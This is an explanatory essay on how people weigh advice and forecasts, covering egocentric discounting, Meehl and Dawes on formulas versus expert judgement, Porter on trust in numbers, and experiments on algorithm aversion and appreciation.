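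The three percentages are imprecise. The paper's combined analysis finds a small difference between the weight people give low-quality and neutral advisers, but its discussion treats 32% and 37% as the same. Studies in which people took little advice may also have gone unpublished, and one standard correction for this lowers the figure for high-quality advisers from 48% to 41%. Most of the participants were Western, as *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* points out, so the finding about individualism is based on relatively few people from other cultures.

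When judges knew nothing special about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way towards the advice on questions with one definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as share prices. In three studies of coffee sales, students gave the advice weights of 0.51, 0.61 and 0.68. People may therefore discount forecasts less than claims about facts, perhaps because they realise how little they know about the future. But Bailey and colleagues put matters of opinion, such as ratings of doctors, in the same category as forecasts, so the 55% isn't a separate estimate for either.

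### How far they should move

Researchers usually compare these weights with 0.50, which means averaging the two estimates, because two people's errors fall on opposite sides of the truth often enough to make averaging a good policy. They did in the Suez question. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge's guess of 1905 was 36 years too late and the adviser's guess of 1830 was 39 years too early. The midpoint, between 1867 and 1868, is almost exactly right, while a judge who moved only 27% of the way toward the adviser would have said 1885.

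Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, show when 0.50 is the right benchmark. They assume that judge and adviser make independent errors and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. Each person's error variance is then the average squared size of his or her errors, and the best weight is

best weight of advice = judge's error variance ÷ (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance)

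This is 0.50 if the two are equally good, and 0.75 if the judge's error variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1. The table uses their model to show the expected squared error of the final estimate for a judge with an error variance of 3 and three possible advisers.

| Weight of advice | Equally good adviser (variance 3) | Better adviser (variance 1) | Worse adviser (variance 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
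| 0.30 | 1.74 | 1.56 | 2.28 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

When the adviser is as good as the judge, a weight of 0.30 on the adviser's forecast gives most of the possible improvement, much as Yaniv found. With the worse adviser, 0.30 is close to ideal, and weighting both forecasts equally gives no improvement. Discounting advice loses the most accuracy when the adviser is much better than the judge, and people presumably consult experts because they are much better.

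The judge also has to guess how accurate the adviser is. If the two are equally accurate but the judge thinks her own error variance is a third of the adviser's, the formula gives the advice a weight of only 0.25, and she would do better to average the two forecasts equally. Bednarik and Schultze find that weighting by perceived ability beats simple averaging when the real difference in ability is fairly large and the judge has a rough idea of it.

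The 0.50 benchmark also fails if the errors are not independent. If the farmer in Telangana and her neighbour both got their monsoon dates from the seed merchant, averaging the two can't remove his mistake. The merchant may also be biasing his forecast to sell seed, which laboratory advisers have no reason to do. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of Jaquiery's thesis, argues that discounting looks irrational only because researchers take a narrow view of the problem. People bring to the laboratory habits from a world where trusting too easily can do them serious harm. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery models advisers who occasionally mislead on purpose, who are less careful than the judge, or who express confidence differently, and expects some discounting to be beneficial in each case. This is a fair defence of discounting as a general habit, but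 the habit doesn't make the students' answers more accurate.

### Why people favour their own estimates

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called the tendency to give one's own estimate more weight than an adviser's egocentric discounting. They argued that it occurs because people know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's number. Yaniv's later results fit this explanation well. The more knowledgeable half of the students, who presumably had more reasons to recall, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. In another experiment, a computer generated the advice, and people gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth than to advice that pointed away from it, although they weren't told which was which. They had probably remembered something that supported the better advice.

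People may also discount advice because they overrate their own judgment. Yaniv's students preferred their own answers even though these were slightly less accurate than their advisers', with an average error of 56 years compared with 50. Yaniv doubts that vanity is the main cause, because the students gave advice more weight when they knew less, which vain people would not do, but people who overrate themselves in general can still notice when they are guessing.

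Some researchers instead point to anchoring, in which people start from their own estimate and adjust too little, however good they think their judgment is. Anchoring would explain a weight of 0.30, but it doesn't easily explain why many people drop their own estimate and adopt the adviser's.

In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) had some participants revise their own estimates after hearing advice and others combine the estimates of two other people. Those combining other people's estimates tended to average them, while those revising their own often ignored the advice, although both groups had the same feedback about past accuracy. So people know how to average but often don't when one of the estimates is their own. Soll and Mannes tested whether this was because people know the reasons behind their own estimates or because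 they believe they are better judges than others, but neither adequately explained the effect. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) similarly argue that having already formed an opinion biases how people weigh the opinions of others. A decision-maker could avoid this bias by hearing the forecast before forming a view, but she would then lose the independent estimate that makes averaging worthwhile.

### Reputation and experience of the adviser

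In the experiments in Bailey's meta-analysis, people could judge a prediction by how its source was described. Describing the source as an expert raised the weight they gave the prediction by about 11 percentage points over a neutral description, a modest effect. The description had this effect whether or not it was true, since people usually had no way to check it.

Decision-makers who deal with the same adviser repeatedly can learn from the results. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations formed rapidly and that people revised them asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. They connect this with a general tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Bailey and colleagues use the same idea to explain why people treat an unknown adviser almost like a poor one, since people give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the chance of good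 advice.

It is reasonable for a wrong forecast to lower trust somewhat more than a correct one raises it. Suppose an adviser is either skilled and right 80% of the time, or guessing and right half the time. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that she is skilled by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each wrong one by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. If the odds start out even, three correct forecasts raise the probability that she is skilled to 80%, and a single miss then lowers it to 62%. She needs about two correct forecasts to make up for each mistake, so a judge would be wrong to weigh hits and misses equally, though never forgiving a mistake would be an overreaction.

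Readers of Patrick Murphy's weather almanac were far more forgiving than judges in experiments with feedback, but those judges see every wrong forecast, while the readers had no regular record of Murphy's failures.

### Advice that differs from one's own view

People also judge advice by whether it fits what they already believe. In a second experiment, Yaniv chose advice that was near, moderately far from, or far from each judge's first estimate. The more knowledgeable judges gave this advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17, respectively. The less knowledgeable judges gave it weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear pattern. Advice reduced their errors by 27%, compared with 6% for the more knowledgeable group. It makes sense to suspect advice because it is far from your own estimate only if you know the subject well.

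People give less weight to advice that is very close to their own estimate than to advice somewhat farther away. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments, most of them on distances between European capitals or calories in food. A computer generated the advice by raising or lowering the judge's own estimate by a fixed percentage, from 5% up to 150% in the later experiments. When the advice was closest, judges in the first experiment kept their original figure about 80% of the time. Over all six experiments, the weight rose until the advice was about 64% away and then fell slightly, though the fall was not statistically reliable. Yaniv had missed the rise because his "near" advice was already 24 years away from the judge's estimate on average.

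A lower weight doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change in the estimate. Judges who had estimated a journey at 1,000 kilometres changed their estimates more when told it was 2,000 kilometres than when told it was 1,300. Schultze and colleagues found that the absolute shift kept growing as the advice got further from the judge's initial estimate, so even very distant advice had influence. Judges also lose little accuracy by ignoring advice close to their own estimate, since moving toward it could improve the estimate only slightly.

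The habit can do more harm when there are several advisers. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave judges two, four or eight opinions and found that they heavily discounted those furthest from their own. It is often wise to discard opinions far from the middle of the group, but these judges used their own estimate as the reference point. A farmer who expects early rain and asks eight neighbours could listen only to the three who agree with her.

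### Confidence and gut feeling

Advice close to a person's own estimate can make them more confident even when they don't change the estimate. In the same experiments, judges became more confident after hearing such advice, and the increase was smaller when the advice was further from their own figure. But the computer had generated the advice from the judge's own answer, so the agreement was not evidence that the answer was right. The same thing happens when a friend repeats an opinion he got from you. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to people's best guesses and too little to how certain people feel. Advice can bring a person's best guess closer to the truth while making her overconfident about it.

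Bailey and colleagues cite earlier reviews showing that people take less advice when they are confident in their own judgment, although average confidence did not predict the differences between the datasets they pooled. Confidence is a somewhat useful guide to when to take advice, because Yaniv's less knowledgeable students did rely more on their advisers, but people still rely on advisers too little.

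People also judge advisers by their confidence, which is easy to fake. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* that people rated confident advisers low on credibility when they could see that the advisers had been wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers swayed people whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying a confident adviser's record. This helps explain how the pundits Tetlock called hedgehogs, who have one big idea, stayed on television.

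Liking an adviser can have a similar effect. Haran and Weisel, in *Trust is a two way street*, found that people were more willing to follow advisers who had first shown trust in them, although that trust was no evidence of how good the advice was. People may have been returning a favour, or they may have thought better of the adviser afterwards. A bank's financial adviser could produce the same feeling by flattering a customer.

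### What an average hides

Groups can have the same average weight of advice even when their members respond differently to a forecast. For example, ten farmers in each of two villages might expect the rains on 10 June and then hear a forecast of 20 June. In the first village, all ten change their estimate to 13 June. In the second, seven keep their original date and three adopt the forecast. The average weight of advice is 0.30 in both villages. But if the farmers sow on the date they expect rain and the rains come on 20 June, everyone in the first village sows a week early, while three farmers in the second sow on time.

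Soll and Larrick (2009) pointed out that people often choose between their own estimate and the advice instead of combining them, and that averaging generally works better. Bednarik and Schultze report that people in Soll and Larrick's data chose one of the two estimates outright in nearly half of cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and used some other weighting in the rest. Yaniv found an average weight on advice of 0.27, with a similar spread. The weight was about 0.3 or less in 58% of answers, about 0.7 or more in 22%, and in between in the remaining fifth.

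Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, treat the use of advice as a decision in two stages. The judge first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. Their dual-hurdle statistical model estimates the probability of each first-stage choice separately from the typical size of the compromise, so researchers can see which stage a given influence affects. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed the data of Schultze and colleagues, they found that advice close to the judge's first estimate got little weight mainly because people declined it outright. The general preference for one's own view appeared in the second stage, where people who compromised still stayed too close to their first estimate. Researchers have since applied the same model to advice from algorithms.

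Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, fitted this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but results varied widely between studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. An organisation that wants its staff to make better use of a forecaster would need to find out whether they give the forecasts too little weight or ignore them altogether. People who move only a third of the way towards a forecast might only need to learn that averaging works, but learning this won't help people who have already decided to ignore the forecaster.

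## Why did experts stay trusted after simple formulas beat them?

Since the 1920s, decision-makers have often been able to get predictions from formulas instead of people. Researchers soon began comparing the formulas with professionals who made the same predictions, and the formulas nearly always did as well or better. Yet most professionals kept working as before, and the people who relied on them kept trusting them.

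### From judging to counting

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people whom Illinois had released on parole. For each person, he counted how many of 21 equally weighted facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, were good or bad signs in the opinion of experts. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the prisoners' chances. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

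A 1941 study compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was correct for about 90% of the patients who went into remission, and the psychiatrists were correct for about 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the scale's items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, so the scale had no better information than they did.

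Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about twenty studies comparing expert judgment with simple formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction "clinical" if a person combined the facts in her head, and "statistical" if a fixed rule combined them, so that the same facts always gave the same answer. The distinction is only about how the facts are combined, so a formula can use a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn" as easily as a test score. The rule did at least as well as the person in every study, once a later reviewer had corrected an error in one of them.

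### How a crude formula can win

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula did not need carefully chosen weights to beat experts. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers gave the same students a few years later, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dawes then put each student's test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them up. This sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings.

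The comparison was a little unfair to the committee. Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students, and the applicants the committee had liked least were missing from the sample. But he found similar gaps between formulas and judges where the judges had not chosen the students. He also predicted couples' happiness by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Of 30 couples who called themselves happy, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love.

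Adding up a few facts can beat an expert who knows which of them matter most, because irrelevant things also influence the expert's judgment. Suppose a parole board knows three facts about each prisoner, which are uncorrelated with one another and have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with success on parole. An expert sensibly gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1, but half of the variation in her ratings comes from the prisoner's manner, the previous case and how tired she is, none of which is related to the outcome.

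| How the three facts are combined | Correlation with success on parole |
|---|---|
| Best possible weights | 0.54 |
| The expert's weights, applied the same way every time | 0.53 |
| Equal weights | 0.52 |
| The expert's actual ratings | 0.38 |

With equal weights, the correlation is the sum of the three separate correlations divided by the square root of three, or 0.9 ÷ 1.73, which is about 0.52. The choice of weights has little effect on accuracy as long as each fact counts in the right direction. Inconsistency reduces accuracy much more, and a formula avoids it by treating the same facts the same way every time.

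The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed the same effect with real experts in 1970. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. He then estimated from their answers how much weight each psychologist gave each score, and used those weights in a formula to diagnose the same patients. For 26 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on, although the average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31.

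Dawes and a colleague later tried random weights on the same patients, keeping only the direction of each score. The random weights scored 0.30, about as well as the copies of the psychologists, and equal weights scored 0.34. In two studies in which students predicted other students' grades, the judges scored 0.33 and 0.37, while equal weights scored 0.60 both times. The judges' ideas about which facts mattered more apparently added nothing.

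Experts still have to choose the facts that a formula uses, and they may have to observe them too. In a 1972 study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated various features, then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on their ratings of the features did. Dawes and his colleague concluded that one had to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

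Calculated weights can beat equal weights when there are enough past cases. A computer can find the weights that best fit those cases, but when there are few, it also fits chance patterns in them. At Oregon, weights calculated from half the students reached only 0.38 when Dawes tested them on the rest. He thought a formula needed about 15 or 20 past cases for each fact before calculated weights were worth using. Goldberg had data on plenty of patients, and calculated weights reached 0.46 on them, well ahead of equal weights.

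### The score after 136 studies

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the largest review of these comparisons. It covers 136 studies that tested human against mechanical predictions about health or human behaviour, from throat infections to business failures. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate.

Grove and Meehl had already given the main results in their 1996 article. They counted a study as a draw if the difference in accuracy was smaller than the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula won in 64 studies, 64 were draws, and the experts won in 8. Those eight had no profession or subject in common that would suggest where experts might have an advantage. The experts' training and experience made little difference to the results.

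"Formulas beat experts" is a slight exaggeration, since the formulas tied about as often as they won. But in most studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, which should have helped them. A tie is also a reason to use the formula, because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision.

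### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the professionals' best objection. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, and then a researcher learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Sticking to 84% would be absurd. A doctor or parole officer can argue that many of her cases include a similar fact, one that is decisive but too rare for anyone to have put in the formula.

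Grove and Meehl reply with an arithmetic argument. Suppose an expert and a formula each predict success or failure for 100 parolees and agree about 70 of them. They are equally accurate on those 70. In each of the other 30 cases, exactly one of them is right, so if the expert usually has a good reason to disagree, she will be right in more than 15 and have the better total. But experts hardly ever had the better total. When the formula did better, the experts must have been wrong in most of the disagreements, and when the two did equally well, the experts were right in only half of them, which is no better than chance.

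This doesn't prove that experts are bad at spotting exceptions like the broken leg. Many of their disagreements with the formula probably came from inconsistency, which could hide a smaller number of justified exceptions. Grove and Meehl accept this, and they knew of no study that had separated the two. They advise experts to overrule a formula only rarely, in cases that resemble the leg in a cast. A cast is easy to see, and its effect on a person's plans for the evening is well understood. A parole officer can be much less sure that a prisoner has reformed, or what effect that would have.

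In practice, people readily overrule formulas. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who did better. A formula looks stupid when it ignores a relevant fact, such as a broken leg, while an expert's mistakes usually look like bad luck. Dawes suggested that clinicians keep records of their own predictions so that they would remember their failures as well as their successes.

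### Dignity, blame and understanding

Dawes overheard a young woman at a fair in Los Angeles complaining that a psychology department had rejected her on "mere numbers", without an interview. She asked how they could tell what she was like. Dawes thought they couldn't have told from an interview either, whereas her grades at least summed up more than three years of work. He also pointed out that when a university admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it has to reject someone with a higher score, who may have had an equal talent that nobody looked for.

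Grove and Meehl are harsher. They think a professional who uses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting her own feelings before the other person's good. In their example, a patient asks how many people die during an operation and is told that statistics don't apply to her because she is unique, an answer no patient would accept.

Choosing which statistics to use can still be difficult. At 75, Meehl had one chance of dying within a year when grouped with white men his age, a higher one when grouped with men who had a damaged heart valve, and a lower one when grouped with men who had quit smoking and walked five miles a day. Each figure would be correct for its group, and no rule for choosing the group is perfect. An expert who relies on her judgement has the same problem, though she may not notice it. Accuracy is also not all that people want when they ask for individual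 treatment. The rejected applicant might have wanted to hear the reasons or correct a mistake in her file, and a university could let her do both while using a formula.

Professionals also have to answer for their mistakes. A psychiatrist who recommends a prisoner's release on her own judgement, and turns out to be wrong, can say that her colleagues would have done the same. She may find it harder to explain why she followed a formula against her instincts. But if the formula is more accurate, ignoring it will lead to more mistakes over the years, and she is responsible for those too. Someone still has to be in charge when a formula is used, to notice when it has gone out of date. This is difficult because people tend to become less vigilant when a machine is doing the work.

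The most persuasive reason to trust expert judgement may be the feeling of understanding a person. Daniel Kahneman, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on judgement, assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Kahneman and Klein, describes how he felt he had got to know each candidate and could tell how well the candidate would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt he understood the next candidate just as well. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity.

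People who make formulas publish how weakly they predict. When Dawes proposed one for graduate admissions, a dean objected that its correlation with later success was only 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee, and that "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation between students and one of 0.2 for only 4%. He thought the dean was assuming that somebody could predict the rest. This helps to explain why outsiders, as well as the experts themselves, kept trusting expert judgment. Experts' accuracy usually hadn't been measured, so people could imagine that it was higher than the formulas' published figures.

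### When intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, had better reasons for trusting intuition. In the 1980s he and his colleagues asked fire crew commanders how they chose between ways of tackling a fire. They found that a commander usually recognised the type of fire, thought of just one plan, and ran through it in his head. If he saw a problem he changed the plan, and he considered another only if he couldn't make the first one work.

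Other researchers studied nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. The researchers questioned them about particular babies and found a set of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed these findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff.

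Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and in 2009 reported that they mostly didn't. They agreed that intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory, and that it deserves trust only under two conditions:

- The situation must contain reliable signs of what is going to happen.
- The expert must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick and clear feedback.

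A burning building meets the first condition, and an experienced commander has usually met the second. Long-range political forecasting meets neither, which fits the poor results of the experts Tetlock tested. An expert's confidence is not one of the conditions, because people feel much the same whether or not an intuition comes from skill.

Most of the contests that formulas won were in fields such as parole and psychiatric prognosis, where the signs are weak and the results come late. A formula can pick up weak signs from hundreds of cases and use them every time. Kahneman and Klein add that formulas also do better where almost everything is predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Even in the fields that suit intuition, Klein's evidence does not quite address Meehl's, because researchers like Klein usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and the best person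 in a profession may still be worse than a formula.

People who are skilled at one task also tend to be trusted at others. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company but poor at detecting fraud, and both she and her clients may struggle to tell where her skill ends. A patient who has watched a psychiatrist calm a frightened relative has good reason to respect him, but hasn't learned whether he can predict who will relapse.

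### The fields that switched

Twenty years after the big meta-analysis, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) could still cite studies showing that clinicians, companies and professional forecasters made little use of algorithms. Insurers and lenders were the main exceptions. From 1762, the Equitable, a London life insurer, used a table of deaths to set its premiums by age. Modern insurers still send applicants to a doctor, but Grove and Meehl note that the company follows the statistics when a strong statistical finding contradicts the doctor's recommendation.

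Formulas took over consumer lending in the second half of the twentieth century. The American economist David Durand devised a points system for instalment loans in 1941, and in 1956 an engineer, Bill Fair, and a mathematician, Earl Isaac, founded a company to sell such systems to lenders. Kahneman and Klein think the change made lending faster, cheaper and fairer, because a formula takes the decision away from people who may be prejudiced against an applicant's sex or race. A formula can still put some groups at a disadvantage if it uses facts correlated with race, such as where people live.

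In a 1976 study, 43 loan officers tried to identify which of 60 firms had gone bankrupt, and they were right about 74% of the time. Dawes noticed that dividing each firm's assets by its liabilities gave the right answer for 80% of them.

Lenders and insurers had thousands of similar cases with definite outcomes, which suited formulas, and they had a strong reason to care about averages. An insurer with 10,000 customers needs to know only roughly how many will die this year, not which ones. If it sets premiums badly, it loses money, and a competitor with a more accurate mortality table can take its best customers. When a psychiatrist predicts badly, the patient or the public suffers most of the harm, and perhaps nobody ever adds it up. Managers could also change the method their loan officers used, while doctors largely decided for themselves how to practise.

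### Numbers as a defence

The historian Theodore Porter offers a more political explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argues that governments and businesses adopted strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders didn't trust their personal judgement, whereas people usually suppose that they copied the use of numbers from the successful sciences. On his university page, *Theodore Porter*, he describes the habit of calculating public decisions as a response to "a political culture marked by distrust of elites". In Florin's interview with him, *The Greatest Number*, he says that accountants and engineers would often have preferred to make exceptions, as doctors did, but lacked the credibility to do so.

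One of his examples is about actuaries. After a series of insurance scandals in Victorian Britain, the government tried to impose standard accounting methods on insurance firms. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how actuaries and accountants fended this off by asking the public to rely on their skill and judgement. The actuaries, whose job was to calculate people's chances of dying, had enough standing to keep fixed rules out of their own work.

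Early credit scoring doesn't fit Porter's thesis especially well. Finance companies and department stores were buying scoring systems by the 1960s, before regulators took much interest, because they wanted to lose less money and process applications faster. If distrust played a part, it was head offices' distrust of their own branch staff's judgement.

The later spread of credit scoring fits this explanation much better. In 1974 Congress banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender with a points system could show that it applied the same rule to everyone, which was hard to show if its loan officers relied on their impressions. Federal rules even let lenders with a properly tested system use an applicant's age in ways that were not allowed when they relied on personal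 judgement. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders across the United States, began to recommend credit scores. They could compare scores from different lenders, but could hardly check the judgement of thousands of loan officers.

Porter's thesis also fits some smaller cases. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a committee at his university use a points system to share out cuts in fellowships, and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted one because it realised it could not defend cuts based on intuition. The federal parole board also adopted a points score in the 1970s, when prisoners, judges and members of Congress complained that its decisions were arbitrary. The score was similar to the one Burgess had worked out over forty years earlier. Doctors had faced much less pressure to defend their decisions, because their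 patients already trusted them.

If institutions adopt numbers to protect themselves, the numbers don't have to be accurate. During the New Deal, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation fought over water projects. The Corps wanted flood control, the Bureau wanted irrigation, and each supported its case with its own calculations of costs and benefits. A lender could not rely on inaccurate numbers for long, because within a few years it would find out how many of its borrowers had failed to pay.

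## Do people trust a machine's forecast more or less than a person's?

When doctors and parole boards ignored formulas, they may have distrusted formulas in particular, or they may just have preferred their own judgement, as people do when they discount a colleague's advice. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations with experiments in which people can rely on either a person or a machine. In 2015 one team reported algorithm aversion, which means relying on an algorithm less than on a human who is no more accurate. In 2019 another team reported algorithm appreciation, which means giving the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm. The two teams studied quite different situations, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

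### Betting on a model after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a laboratory to act as university admissions officers. The participants had to predict how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class, from facts such as test scores, work experience and interview quality. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

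Most participants began with a practice round of 15 students. One group made forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second group saw only the model's forecasts and results, and a third group did both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

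The model's forecasts were clearly better, with a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were much less likely to bet on it. The published test statistics imply that seeing both the model's and the participants' results cut the share choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points, compared with people who hadn't seen the model perform.

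In two of four further studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people predicted where each American state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model was wrong by about four places on average and the participants by about eight. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to bet on it, but the drop was much smaller, around 15 percentage points in the larger study. Among people in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

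Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of results, and for 610 of them the model had done better. Even these 610 were generally less likely to choose the model than people who knew nothing about its performance, although in one of the airline studies the difference could have been due to chance.

Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives late. She dismisses her own mistake, but she might stop using her satnav if it made the same one. Participants' confidence ratings fit this example. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested it, while seeing a human's errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

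The first study also asked people to estimate how often the forecasts in each set would fall within five percentiles of the truth. The last row of the table gives the actual shares, which follow from the average bonuses.

| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own results | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's results | 28% | 33% |
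| Both sets of results | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual share* | *18%* | *14%* |

People who had seen the model's errors had a more realistic opinion of it than people who hadn't. Before seeing it perform, people expected far too much. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. People also learned from their own errors. Those who saw only their own results lowered their estimate of their own performance from 37% to 27%. It was therefore reasonable to think less of the model after seeing it perform, but people made a mistake when comparing it with themselves. Those who had seen both sets of results still thought on average that the model was slightly better, yet most of them bet on themselves.

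People apparently choose a model over a person only if the model seems better. Across the five studies, most participants who had equal confidence in the model and the human chose to bet on the human. This preference may be intuitive, but participants also had a reason for it, since they rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and spotting underrated candidates. A fixed formula does repeat the same kind of error, but nobody received results during the ten forecasts that counted, so the human forecasters had no chance to learn either.

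### The same number under a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, suspected that earlier research had confused distrust of algorithms with people's attachment to their own opinions. In most of their six experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers then compared the two groups' weight of advice, which is how far people moved toward the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice.

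The first task was to guess from a photograph how heavy a man was. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. People gave this advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other participants. In the next experiment, people forecast songs' ranks on the next Billboard chart, and the weights were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people. The algorithm also got more weight, 0.38 compared with 0.26, when a third group predicted how much a stranger would enjoy a date with someone, even though that seems like a question for a human adviser. Older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones.

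These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, many of them experts on judgement, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average the researchers expected human advice to get 14 percentage points more weight than machine advice, but it got about 11 points less.

The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was a person's own judgement. Using Dietvorst's airline task, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. They were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in another participant.

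The preference for algorithmic advice also disappeared among professionals. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in American national security, most of them for the government. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

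Three forecasts are too few to show that the professionals' caution was generally a mistake. One piece of advice gave a 12% chance to an event that happened, so anyone who followed it closely did badly on that question. But the professionals' behaviour fits Yaniv's finding with students that people who know more about a subject take less advice about it. An organisation that wants its experts to use a model may meet more resistance than a company that offers the same model to its customers.

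People who show algorithm appreciation may still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. The first group moved their own estimates about a quarter of the way towards the advice, when about half would have been right. The second group moved about a third of the way, but this was a larger shortfall, because the average of 314 people's guesses is usually so much better than any one guess that they should have moved almost all the way.

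### Why both results can be true

In the main experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people chose between a model's forecasts and their own, while in most of those by Logg and colleagues (2019), they received outside advice and could combine it with their own view. Logg and colleagues gave people no information about the algorithm's past accuracy, while Dietvorst's participants avoided the model when they had seen it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that before seeing those mistakes, Dietvorst's participants had either preferred the model or been about evenly split.

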